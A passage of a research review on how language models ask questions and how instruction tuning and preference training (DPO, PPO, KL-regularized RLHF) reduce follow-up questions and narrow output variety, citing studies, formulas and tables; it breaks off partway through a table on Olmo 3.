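In the datasets that name the model, the curious share ranged from 20% for Llama-2-7b-chat to 54% for GPT-4, with the Claude models between 43% and 48%. One entry, llama-13b, has the same name as Meta's original base model, which other developers fine-tuned on example responses to make Alpaca, Vicuna, Koala and WizardLM. The 13-billion-parameter versions of those four models scored 22% to 25%, compared with 26% for llama-13b.

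That small drop is consistent with instruction tuning making questions blander, but the comparison is far from a controlled test, because different users brought different requests to each model. GPT-4 and the Claude models had much more preference training than Alpaca or Vicuna, yet they asked a much larger share of curious questions. They were also stronger models in general, so their lead doesn't show that preference training helped.

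How curious the assistant's questions are may depend more on the user's message than on the model. In WildChat, about 70% of the assistant's questions were curious when the user had just put forward an argument or piece of reasoning, compared with about 57% when the user had asked "why". Some of the apparent differences in curiosity may therefore be differences in topic, as in CUEST.

The named models are also old, and assistants' habits have changed since. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) scored assistants on whether they ask clarifying questions. Twelve older models scored under 10%, while GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored between 62% and 81%. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that on complex programming tasks, Anthropic's Claude Code stops to ask questions more often than users interrupt it.

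At least some of this change comes from post-training. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* explains that the company puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces pausing rather than assuming. Post-training can therefore make a model ask more questions, but these are mostly requests for missing information, and the training might not make the model more curious about other people.

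### What the questions do to users

Borah and colleagues also looked at what users wrote next. They paired each curious question with a non-curious one from the same model family and on the same broad topic, choosing the closest match on features such as the length of the user's previous message. They then used GPT-5-mini to judge, for up to 2,000 pairs per dataset, whether the user's next message showed curiosity.

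Users showed curiosity more often after a curious question, by 12 percentage points in WildChat, 14 in ShareGPT and about 10 in LMSYS-Chat-1M. In OASST1 the difference was 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. Users' replies to curious questions were also 3 to 11 words longer in the three model datasets. But users were not consistently more likely to ask a question of their own, and in LMSYS-Chat-1M they were slightly less likely to.

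Part of the effect is almost built in. A user can answer "Would you like me to continue?" with one word, whereas a question about assumptions calls for some reasoning. The matching was also loose. The usual check is the standardized difference,

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{curious}} - \bar{x}_{\text{other}}}{s},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average of some feature in each group and $s$ is its standard deviation. Statisticians often treat anything above 0.1 as a warning. In WildChat, $d$ was 0.81 for the length of the assistant's response and 0.27 for the number of words such as "why" and "how" in the user's previous message. The users who received curious questions were already writing more inquisitively. The researchers adjusted for this statistically when they compared reply length and wording, and most of those differences remained, but the 10-to-14-point estimates come from the matched pairs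 without that adjustment.

As a further check, they weighted the comparison group so that it more closely resembled the situations in which models ask curious questions. If $e_i$ is the estimated probability that an assistant would ask a curious question in situation $i$, and $Y_i$ measures the user's reply, the estimated effect is

$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in \text{curious}} Y_i - \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{other}} w_i Y_i}{\sum_{i \in \text{other}} w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e_i}{1 - e_i},$$

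where $N$ is the number of curious questions. A comparison turn with a 50% chance of a curious question gets a weight of 1, and one with a 20% chance gets 0.25. Curious questions still preceded longer replies with more signs of reasoning. The estimates were largest among users who had already been the most inquisitive, so the questions may do more to encourage people who are already exploring than to get others started.

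It is also unclear whether the effect lasts. In a separate sample, the researchers followed users for five turns. After curious questions, users showed slightly less curiosity for the first three turns, no difference at the fourth and 1.4 points more at the fifth. The researchers interpret the late rise as a sign that curiosity may emerge gradually, but every confidence interval included zero, so the sample is not good evidence of a rise or a fall.

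### When people want to be asked

In a more controlled comparison, the researchers showed 50 people in the US a user's message with three possible replies: a direct answer, an ordinary question and a curious question. In one example, the user is considering a career change but worries about regretting it. The curious reply asks which parts of the current job would be hardest to give up.

Participants most often preferred the direct answer and found it most natural, but they more often chose the curious question as the reply that would make them keep thinking. Reflective and exploratory questions did best and causal ones worst. Participants welcomed questions more when the user wanted advice or help with creative work or research, and less when the user wanted an explanation. When the researchers combined the votes on whether a question was stimulating, appropriate and not burdensome, 18 questions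 were clearly useful, 39 clearly were not, and the votes on 36 were too close to decide.

The direct answer always came first in the list, which may have favored it. The ordinary question could also be a weak alternative. In the career example, it only asks whether the user would like a straightforward answer. The preference for direct answers still matters for the claim about training, because preference training would reward such answers.

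Questions can also do harm that users don't notice. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment, and an assistant that either responded at once or first asked two questions about their preferences. Some responses broke a requirement the user had stated, such as a one-week deadline. People who had answered questions were more satisfied, but they spent 55 seconds reading each response, compared with 81 seconds without questions, and accepted 60% of responses unchanged, compared with 46%. They also accepted more of the faulty responses, 52% compared with 39%.

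People had good reason to accept more of the assistant's advice because it was tailored to their answers, but not to overlook a missed deadline. They were most likely to accept a fault when it concerned something the assistant had asked about. The experiment tested only questions about preferences. Questions about the user's assumptions might have the opposite effect.

A model can easily be prompted to ask curious questions. In a pilot on 80 messages, Borah and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini asked a curious question in 1% of responses when told to answer directly, 53% when told to ask if needed and 84% when told to be curious. The pilot shows that the model can ask such questions after post-training, but it does not establish the model's default behaviour, because all three conditions included an instruction about how to respond.

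### Mathematics problems and comments on essays

Teaching materials allow a closer comparison, because people and models did the same work. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) compared models' output with 1,477 mathematics problems from one published curriculum and 3,021 comments that 61 American teachers wrote on students' essays. The models wrote the problems on request, as in CUEST, but nothing required an essay comment to be a question, so the comments are more like conversation.

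The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-3.6-27B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The researchers did not include a base model or measure cultural content. They used Claude Sonnet 5 to sort the problems and comments by what students were asked to do, and its labels matched human labels in 88% to 96% of a sample.

| What the material asks or does | People | Models, prompted directly |
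|---|---|---|
| Problem asks for a computation | 49% | 81% |
| Comment asks for a mechanical fix | 48% | 73% |
| Comment supplies a correction | 25% | 56% |
| Comment gives a command | 47% | 73% |

A computation problem might be to solve $3x + 5 = 20$. The curriculum also had students explain the mistake in a wrong solution, match equations to graphs, or invent five numbers with a mean of 10 and a median of 12. Problems about analyzing reasoning and connecting representations each made up less than 1% of the models' output. In the essay comments, the models used both open and closed questions less often than teachers did.

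The mathematics comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because curriculum writers plan a set of problems to cover a unit, whereas a directly prompted model writes one problem at a time. Two other prompts addressed this by requesting 20 responses at once. One also asked the model to estimate each response's probability, and the other asked for responses reflecting diverse instructional values. With these prompts, the share of computation problems fell to 64%, still well above the curriculum's 49%, and the rarest types stayed about as rare.

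Across the models, these prompts mainly produced new wording and numbers for familiar kinds of exercise. Yet with the first prompt, Gemini's problems were as varied in meaning as the human ones, with an average similarity of 0.34 between problems compared with 0.35 for people. Someone who measured only the similarity of texts could easily conclude that prompting had solved the problem.

Tan and colleagues also trained the two smallest models further on the human material. Direct preference optimization, with human work as the preferred response, barely changed the mix of comments. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the models directly on the teachers' comments, had a larger effect. After fine-tuning, 41.5% of the models' comments contained a question, compared with 27% of the teachers' comments in the training data.

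Many of the new questions were stock phrases such as "Why is this relevant?", whereas one teacher asked a student writing about censorship for examples of things in the room that might offend people. The fine-tuned models also used a smaller vocabulary than the teachers and repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often. Fine-tuning on people's questions therefore made the models ask more questions, but these were more generic than the teachers' questions. This gives some support to the idea that instruction tuning can reinforce generic question patterns. However, both models had already been through post-training, and without their base versions there is no way to tell whether the blandness was new.

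## Question asking before and after each training stage

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared models before and after post-training, which Tan and colleagues did not do. It counted the models' questions but did not judge how bland those questions were.

They were interested in common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that people in a conversation share. They counted three *grounding acts* that people use to build it:

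- A clarifying question checks what the other person meant, as in "Do you mean your family or people in general?"
- A follow-up question asks for more, as in "Are you happy about the new position?"
- An acknowledgement is a message that does nothing except signal understanding, such as "I see".

Follow-up questions sound natural with "O.K." in front and clarifying questions sound awkward, which is one way to tell them apart.

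### Scoring when a model asks

The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three English-language collections, covering emotional support, language lessons and appeals for charity. In each conversation, one participant has an expert role, such as the teacher. For each expert message, they gave a model the preceding conversation and a short instruction, such as to role-play a therapist, and had it write the next message. This produced a human message and a model message for the same situation, a pairing that chat logs don't contain. GPT-4 then labeled the grounding acts in both sets of messages.

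The *base rate* is the share of messages that contain a given act. It does not reveal whether the model asks at the moments when a person would, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of turns on which the person and the model match, meaning that both used the act or neither did. $p_e$ is the share on which they would match if each used the act at its usual rate but on random turns. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

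In the emotional-support conversations, people asked a follow-up in 27.9% of their messages and GPT-3.5 did so in 10.8%. By chance, both would ask in 3% of turns and neither would in 64%, so the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is about 0.67. The reported kappa of 0.12 corresponds to agreement on about 71% of turns, which is barely better than chance.

Even experts agree only moderately on follow-ups. When the researchers had pairs of therapists and counselors write the next message for 50 of the same situations, their kappa was 0.36, which is a fairer target for a model than 1.

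Across the three collections, GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a grounding act. In the language lessons, though, it asked follow-ups almost as often as teachers did (11.6% compared with 12.0%). Agreement on when to ask them was low, with a kappa of 0.17, so the model mostly asked at different moments than the teachers did.

### What changed at each stage

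To separate the training stages, Shaikh and colleagues trained the base model Mistral 7B themselves. They saved ten versions during supervised fine-tuning and ten more during DPO, and ran the emotional-support test on each. Agreement with people, measured by kappa, showed no detectable trend during fine-tuning but fell during DPO. The correlation between DPO training steps and kappa was −0.70 for follow-ups, −0.89 for acknowledgements and −0.78 for clarifying questions, or −0.79 on average.

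The correlation of −0.79 is for agreement, not for how often the model asked questions. It also comes from a single training run, so the ten versions are not independent tests. DPO started from the fine-tuned version with the highest agreement, and a score chosen for being high tends to drop afterwards even if nothing has changed. The flat result for fine-tuning compares only versions saved during that stage, so it would miss a sudden change in the first few steps.

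A second experiment fills that gap by including the untuned model. The researchers tested versions of Llama 7B from Archangel, a set of models that others had released for comparing training methods. The preference data used in training came from people. Each cell gives the base rate, with kappa in parentheses.

| Who wrote the message | Follow-ups | Clarifying questions | Acknowledgements |
|---|---|---|---|
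| People | 27.9% (0.36) | 3.1% (0.48) | 12.9% (0.30) |
| Base model | 15.6% (0.18) | 3.0% (0.14) | 15.3% (0.23) |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 15.2% (0.19) | 2.2% (0.14) | 16.7% (0.29) |
| After fine-tuning and DPO | 11.2% (0.12) | 2.1% (0.05) | 16.1% (0.18) |
| After fine-tuning and PPO | 12.1% (0.13) | 2.6% (0.07) | 14.1% (0.20) |

Shaikh and colleagues report that PPO lowered the base rate by an average of 7.0% and kappa by an average of 39.0%, relative to the fine-tuned model. The base rate fell by 20% for follow-ups and 16% for acknowledgements, but rose by 15% for clarifying questions.

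The rise in clarifying questions is probably noise, since it amounts to about four extra questions across roughly 1,100 supporter messages in the test. The difference in follow-ups between the base and fine-tuned models is also about four messages, which supports the conclusion that instruction tuning did not change how often the model asks them. DPO removed about 44 follow-ups and PPO about 34, and these drops are harder to attribute to chance.

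The table also shows that the base model already asked far fewer follow-ups than people did, though the researchers do not dwell on this. About three-quarters of the gap between people and the DPO version existed before any post-training. Some of that gap may reflect the test itself, since the human supporters had taken a tutorial on how to give support, and a base model may respond poorly to an instruction to play a therapist. But some may also come from pretraining. In *Navigating Rifts*, Shaikh and colleagues draw on work by Hewitt and colleagues to argue that untuned models already lean toward carrying out instructions, probably because pretraining data contain so many examples of it.

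In the Mistral models, DPO lowered follow-ups from 20% to 16% of messages but raised acknowledgements from 12% to 19% and clarifying questions from 0.5% to 0.9%, so the total number of grounding acts rose. The researchers' statement that preference training reduced grounding acts whatever the model or method is therefore too broad. The rate of follow-ups and agreement on when to use each act did fall in every comparison.

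OpenAI's models give further reason to doubt that instruction tuning is to blame. GPT-3.5-instruct, which OpenAI trained by an older procedure, asked follow-ups in 29% of its messages, about as often as people. The chat version of GPT-3.5 asked them in 11% and GPT-4 in 12%. OpenAI hasn't published enough about how it trained these models for outsiders to tell what caused the difference, but a model can evidently follow instructions and still ask questions.

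The chat version could still ask questions, too. When told to use clarifying questions, follow-ups and acknowledgements, it raised its follow-up rate to 42%, well above the human rate. Agreement on follow-ups doubled to a kappa of 0.26, but agreement on clarifying questions slipped from chance level to slightly below it. The main change was in the model's default behaviour, and an instruction corrected how often it asked more easily than when it asked.

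### Judging one reply at a time

Shaikh and colleagues then looked for questions in the training data. In UltraChat, which they used for fine-tuning, the assistant asked a question in only 11.8% of conversations. In UltraFeedback, which they used for DPO, 13.8% of the preferred responses contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. Training on these pairs pushes a model away from asking questions, because when only one response in a pair contained a question, it was usually the rejected one.

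Preference data may discourage questions less than the counts imply, because the search included every kind of question, and a response with a rhetorical question or a closing offer of help might have been rejected for some other reason. But this effect fits the results well. Fine-tuning data that contain few questions give a model little practice in asking them, whereas preference data can penalize asking.

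The researchers attribute this to raters judging single replies. Raters can see whether an answer is clear and relevant, but the benefit of a question appears only after the user has replied and the assistant has responded again, when the rating is already over. The rater in UltraFeedback was a language model, but it too judged responses without seeing what came next.

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate that the same explanation holds, and they test what happens when responses are rated later in the conversation. Suppose an American and a British user both ask who won last year's football championship. A direct answer about the NFL looks complete but helps only the American. Asking "Which kind of football?" looks like a delay, but it allows both users to get the right answer.

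To capture this, the researchers had simulated users answer each clarifying question and scored the final answers. If $k$ users asked the same question, user $i$ wanted the answer $y_i$ and the model eventually gave $\hat{y}_i$, the score was

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i].$$

In the football example, the direct answer scores 1/2 and the clarifying question scores 1. When the two types of response tied, the researchers preferred the direct answer so that the model would not learn to ask unnecessary questions.

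Zhang and colleagues trained three base models in this way, first by supervised fine-tuning on clarifying questions and then on the new preferences. Compared with models trained on ordinary single-reply preferences, these models scored 4% to 5% higher on how well their answers covered the different users' expected answers. They were also 3% more accurate at judging whether to ask a question. Preference training therefore doesn't inherently discourage questions, and its effect depends heavily on what the raters see. This doesn't prove that single-reply ratings caused the decline in Archangel, since the study used short factual questions and simulated users who cooperated whenever the clarifying question made sense.

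Rating whole conversations could also introduce a new bias. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who had answered two clarifying questions felt better understood and wrote fewer follow-up requests, even though they missed more mistakes. Raters who answer such questions might reward an assistant for asking them, regardless of how good its final answer is.

### Newer assistants still tend to answer

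More recent studies also mostly find that models rarely ask questions. For *Navigating Rifts*, Shaikh and colleagues trained a model to predict how users would continue a conversation. They used its predictions to select about 1,700 opening requests from WildChat, some that seemed to need a question and others that did not. GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other assistants asked the expected kind of question in 2.2% of the cases that seemed to need one, and correctly did not ask in 96% of the others.

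The expected response is open to dispute in some cases. "What causes tailbone pain?" supposedly needs clarification, but a list of common causes would be a reasonable reply. "I need to remove a heart" also supposedly needs it, and that request seems impossible to answer without asking.

*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on requests to a commercial assistant. Over half of a sample of 5,000 requests lacked important information, as when a user asks for a laptop recommendation without giving a budget. The models asked a question in fewer than 11% of such cases, and larger models were not clearly better. The researchers blame single-turn training and rewards for direct answers, but they did not test this explanation.

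Their result is hard to reconcile with the much higher scores of GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude Opus 4.1 for asking clarifying questions on HumanAgencyBench. Missing information may be more obvious in that benchmark's requests. Current assistants can apparently notice some gaps and ask about them, but they often guess in ordinary use.

Language models also have trouble when a person tries to repair a misunderstanding. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a person and a model worked on a shared task by chat, sometimes without seeing the same view. The model often failed to clarify what it meant, even when asked, and failed to update its assumptions after a correction. Both partners made less effort to clarify when they could not see the same view, which is when they most needed to.

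All three studies tested fully trained assistants. They show that the tendency not to ask questions has persisted across several generations of models, but the evidence that preference training contributes to it still comes mainly from the two 7-billion-parameter models in *Grounding Gaps*.

### Writing as the user

In CUEST, assistants had to write questions as members of the public would, which is closer to playing the user. Developers often want models to play that role because simulated users are a cheap way to test and train assistants.

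Naous and colleagues compared assistants prompted to play a user with models trained for the part. They took about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT, summarized what each user was after, and trained models to write the user's messages given that summary. They did this twice for each size of Llama model, starting once from the base version and once from the assistant. The results for the 8-billion-parameter models were:

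| Measure | Real users | Prompted assistant | User model trained from the assistant | User model trained from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of wording in opening messages | 94.0% | 81.3% | 89.0% | 94.6% |
| Words shared with the summary | 1.7% | 24.0% | 8.9% | 2.7% |
| Accuracy in ending the conversation (F1) | – | 3.5 | 57.0 | 63.5 |
| Rating as human-written by an AI detector | 90.2% | 0.2% | 56.5% | 80.2% |
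| Stays in the user's role | – | 63.3% | 95.5% | 94.0% |
| Keeps to the user's goal | – | 78.1% | 97.8% | 94.7% |

Real users phrase the same kind of request in many ways, reveal what they want gradually, and leave when they have it. The prompted assistant used less varied wording, repeated much of its brief, and almost never ended the conversation at the right point. GPT-4o did little better, with even less varied wording (74.4%) and a score of 1.4 for ending conversations.

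Naous and colleagues use the second row to measure how well a model spreads a request over several turns, since someone who reveals a goal gradually will repeat less of it in each message. The measure is indirect, because a model could also score well by stating the whole goal at once in different words.

The test of whether a simulated user stays in role reveals the most about question asking. The simulated user asks a quiz question, and the assistant replies that it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. A real user would presumably not know. When GPT-4o played the user, it slipped back into the assistant's role and offered an answer in 61% of cases.

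The last two columns compare two user models that differed only in whether they began as a base model or an assistant. The one that began as a base model was closer to real users in wording, in how little it repeated its brief, in ending conversations and in sounding human. The one that began as an assistant was slightly better at keeping to its role and goal. The 1-billion-parameter models showed much the same pattern, except that they tied on staying in role. Post-training thus affected how the models wrote as users, even after they were trained on hundreds of thousands of real conversations.

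This comparison cannot show which training stage caused the effect, because the assistants had been through both instruction tuning and preference training. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini each did better on three of the six measures, so the comparison also does not support the simple rule that Naous and colleagues present, that stronger assistants are worse at playing users.

Assistants released in 2026 have the same difficulty. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, counted a simulated conversation as natural if at least one of three detectors rated it more likely real than not. GPT-5.6-Sol met this standard in 10.2% of conversations, Kimi K2.6 in 4.9% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 2.1%. Prompted assistants revealed 70% to 77% of the request in their first message, whereas real users revealed 56%. GPT-5.6-Sol used 83 words for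 each part of the request, compared with 34 for real users. Current models are better at ending conversations, but GPT-5.6-Sol still ended only about half of its conversations and Kimi K2.6 nearly two-thirds.

The researchers built their own simulator, UserLM-2.0, from an assistant, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and it passed in 71.8% of conversations. A model that starts as an assistant can therefore still learn to write fairly naturally as a user. The researchers did not train a version from the base model, so this result doesn't contradict the earlier comparison.

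Their experiments with rewards bear more directly on the difference between training stages. After supervised fine-tuning on users' messages, the simulator passed as natural in 68.2% of conversations. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning, with these results:

| Reward for natural writing | Conversations that passed as natural |
|---|---|
| None, only rewards for carrying out the task | 42.0% |
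| A language model rates naturalness from 1 to 5 | 14.0% |
| A language model picks the more natural of a real and a simulated conversation | 24.5% |
| A detector, retrained regularly on real and simulated conversations | 71.8% |

Rewarding the simulator for completing the task made its writing less natural, and having a language model judge naturalness made it much less natural still. The pattern is similar to the one in *Grounding Gaps*, though the task is different. Supervised fine-tuning on human writing did no harm, but optimizing for a judge's approval did, unless the judge kept learning from real examples. Developers who use language models to rate assistants' responses may be unintentionally moving those assistants away from ordinary human writing.

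The choice of user simulator affects people who later use the assistant. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained one assistant with a model prompted to play the user and another with a model fine-tuned on real users' messages. Both simulators came from the same instruction-tuned model. In a study with 283 people, the first assistant did no better than the untrained one, winning 51% of comparisons, while the second won 58%. Giving the prompted simulator different personas helped in automated tests, but it still did not match the fine-tuned simulator. The second assistant also improved markedly on checks for neutrality and cultural sensitivity, although these covered its responses and not its questions.

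### From asking less to asking narrowly

Borah and colleagues offer instruction tuning as an explanation, but the only experiments here that separate it from preference training point to preference training. Fine-tuning barely changed how often models asked follow-ups, while DPO and PPO reduced it. This fits better with their other suggestion, that heavier preference training makes questions more generic. But the base model asked few follow-ups, so pretraining, or how the researchers prompted that model, could matter more than either stage.

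The work on simulated users suggests one way post-training could produce the questions in CUEST. Each CUEST prompt named a single country, so an assistant that tends to repeat its instructions would write questions about that country. In the table above, Llama-3-8B shared 24% of its words with its brief when playing a user, and the user model trained from it repeated its brief three times as much as the one trained from the base model. This evidence is only indirect, because Naous and colleagues did not measure how much an untrained base model would copy.

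Neither line of research measured the cultural range of the models' questions. Shaikh and colleagues suspect that the gaps they found extend to cross-cultural conversations, but all their data are in English. Good follow-up questions in emotional support are about the other person's own life, and a model could ask fewer of them while still asking many questions about other countries. The conversations used to build the user models come from 192 countries, but Naous and colleagues kept only the English ones and did not compare users from different places. A model that varies its wording as much as real users do might still ask every question from the same point of view.

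## Why training toward preferred answers narrows output

Preference training made the models in *Grounding Gaps* ask fewer follow-up questions, perhaps because raters tended to reject responses that contained questions. Such training can also narrow what a model writes more generally, because the usual objective turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. A model can therefore end up giving nearly everyone the answer that slightly more raters liked. Instruction tuning can narrow output too, but in a different way.

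### How a small reward gap grows

In RLHF, developers do not pursue reward alone. They also penalize the model for moving too far from where it started, because otherwise it could learn to exploit the reward model's flaws. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, write the objective for a prompt $x$ as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}).$$

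Here $\pi$ gives the probability of each response $y$, $r$ is the reward, and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model at the start of this training, which has often been through instruction tuning already. The KL divergence measures how far the probabilities have moved:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The penalty is zero if nothing has changed. A larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Many other papers use $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty, which is the reciprocal of $\beta$ as used here, so this section converts their values.

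If the model can represent any set of probabilities and training finds the best one, the result is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{base}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y')}}.$$

Training multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{\beta r}$, then rescales the results to sum to one. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum.

Suppose someone asks whether to move home to care for an aging parent. Of the starting model's responses, 60% stress personal choice and 40% stress family duty, and the reward model scores the first kind 0.2 higher. At $\beta = 10$, training multiplies the ratio of the first kind to the second by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, raising it from 1.5 to about 11.

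| $\beta$ | Personal choice | Family duty |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 65% | 35% |
| 10 | 92% | 8% |
| 50 | 99.997% | 0.003% |

At $\beta = 10$, the penalty stops the model at 92%. Moving there from 60% raises the average reward by about 0.063 and adds a penalty of 0.026, for a net gain of about 0.037. Moving from 60% to 100% would raise the reward by 0.080 but add a penalty of 0.051, for a smaller net gain of about 0.029.

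The example assumes that all responses expressing one perspective earn the same reward. If rewards vary within each perspective, a large $\beta$ gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring responses. A perspective that usually scores lower can then receive the most weight because a few of its responses score very high.

### How a slight majority becomes near-unanimity

A gap of 0.2 does not require much agreement among raters. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the share of raters who prefer response A to response B is

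$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

A gap of 0.2 corresponds to a split of about 55% to 45%. Substituting this into the optimum gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(B)} \left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{\beta}.$$

So training raises the raters' odds to the power $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 10, odds of 55 to 45, or about 1.22 to 1, become about 7.4 to 1.

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term *preference collapse* for when a model virtually ignores minority preferences. In their example, raters split 51% to 49%. With no penalty for departing from the starting model, the best policy is to give the majority's answer every time. With a penalty, which weakens as $\beta$ rises, a model that started out evenly divided would give the majority's answer about 60% of the time at $\beta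 = 10$, 88% at $\beta = 50$ and 98% at $\beta = 100$.

Xiao and colleagues mainly argue that even a perfect reward model would not prevent this. The rewards can match a 51–49 split exactly, and the objective will still exaggerate it. Even at $\beta = 1$, where the raters' odds enter unchanged, the model keeps its starting bias. In the example about the aging parent, it would stress personal choice 65% of the time, although only 55% of raters prefer that answer. Xiao and colleagues note that stopping training early can reduce the problem, but the training target stays biased.

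A model that exactly reproduced the split in its raters' preferences would not necessarily be culturally broad. If nearly all the raters came from one country, the model would still underrepresent people from other countries.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the same formula. *Mode collapse* means that a model settles on one or a few of the many good responses available. At a penalty strength the paper describes as commonly used, equivalent to $\beta = 1000$, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one response more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as another that was equally likely before training. In this case, mode collapse is the optimal solution to the training objective the developers chose.

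They also consider responses with equal rewards, such as two correct solutions to a mathematics problem. The exponential factors then cancel, so the ratio of the responses' probabilities stays the same as in the starting model, whatever the value of $\beta$. If a starting model wrote 99 inward-looking questions for every outward-looking one, and raters liked both equally, preference training at its optimum would not change that ratio. For the two kinds to become equally common, outward-looking questions would need a reward higher by $\log(99)/\beta$, or about 0.46 at $\beta = 10$.

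*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that the penalty prevents mode collapse. It correctly proves that no response the starting model could give ever reaches a probability of exactly zero, but users will almost never see a view with a probability of 0.003%. Someone who asked the model about an aging parent 16 times would have a 75% chance of seeing the minority view at least once at $\beta = 10$, but only about a 0.05% chance at $\beta = 50$.

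Real training may narrow output more than the formula predicts. If answers are rewarded only as right or wrong, training should ideally remove the wrong answers and keep the right ones in the starting model's proportions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a network may be unable to represent those proportions exactly. If the penalty for departing from the starting model is weak, training then tends toward repeating a few reliably right answers, which the network can represent.

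### A preference for familiar text

The argument so far takes the raters' preferences as given. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that those preferences already favor conventional writing. They draw on psychological research showing that people tend to like familiar, easily processed material and to judge it more truthful. They model the reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x),$$

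where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the response's actual merit, $\epsilon$ is noise and $\alpha$ is the strength of the preference for text that a base model finds predictable. The optimum then becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \alpha\beta}\, e^{\beta r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}.$$

If two responses have equal merit, the ratio of their probabilities no longer stays the same, and the more typical response becomes even more likely relative to the other. With $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 10$, the exponent is 5, and a split of 60% to 40% becomes 88% to 12%.

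To check whether raters have this preference, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset of responses rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, then compared each response's helpfulness rating with how predictable the response was. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with those from GLM 4.5, both clearly above zero.

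These estimates cannot be used directly in the formula, because the researchers measured predictability per token and helpfulness on the dataset's own rating scale. The test also controlled only for correctness. Predictable text may be clearer or better organized, so some of the apparent preference for familiar text could be a preference for good writing. That preference would have a similar effect on variety but would be harder to call a bias.

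This part of the theory is probably the most relevant to the questions in CUEST. A question about common reasons for divorce in the UK is presumably more predictable than one about Britain winning the War of 1812. If raters found two lists of questions equally useful, a slight preference for the more familiar list could be enough to make a model's questions generic.

### One answer per prompt

Supervised fine-tuning involves no reward and does not exaggerate majorities. Suppose a share $q_i$ of the training examples for a prompt have response $i$, and the model gives that response probability $p_i$. The average loss is

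$$-\sum_i q_i \log p_i,$$

which is lowest when $p_i = q_i$ for every response. If 55 of 100 examples stressed personal choice and 45 stressed family duty, a perfectly fitted model would reproduce that split.

Instruction-tuning data often contain only one response per prompt. In that case, $q = 1$ for that response, and the loss falls to zero only when the model gives it all the probability. Dierking and colleagues note that this is the optimum for each prompt in the training data. Training therefore penalizes the model for giving probability to any other response, even a good one.

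In practice a model learns from many similar prompts with different responses, so it need not become so certain. How much variety remains depends on where the responses come from. A model that learns from thousands of people sees many ways of answering, while one that learns from another model's output mostly picks up that model's habits. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning has no built-in bias toward collapse. Some models started out more varied than the target data and others less, and fine-tuning could bring either kind closer to it.

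### Variety at each stage of Olmo 3

The theory predicts that preference training will narrow output and that supervised fine-tuning will do so when its data come from few sources. Karouzos and colleagues provide the most detailed test. They measured variety as the average difference in meaning between responses to the same prompt, using numerical representations of whole responses. They compared three lines of models trained from the same 7-billion-parameter base. The Think line learned to reason at length before answering, the Instruct line learned to answer directly, and the RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Changes are in percentage points of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

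| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
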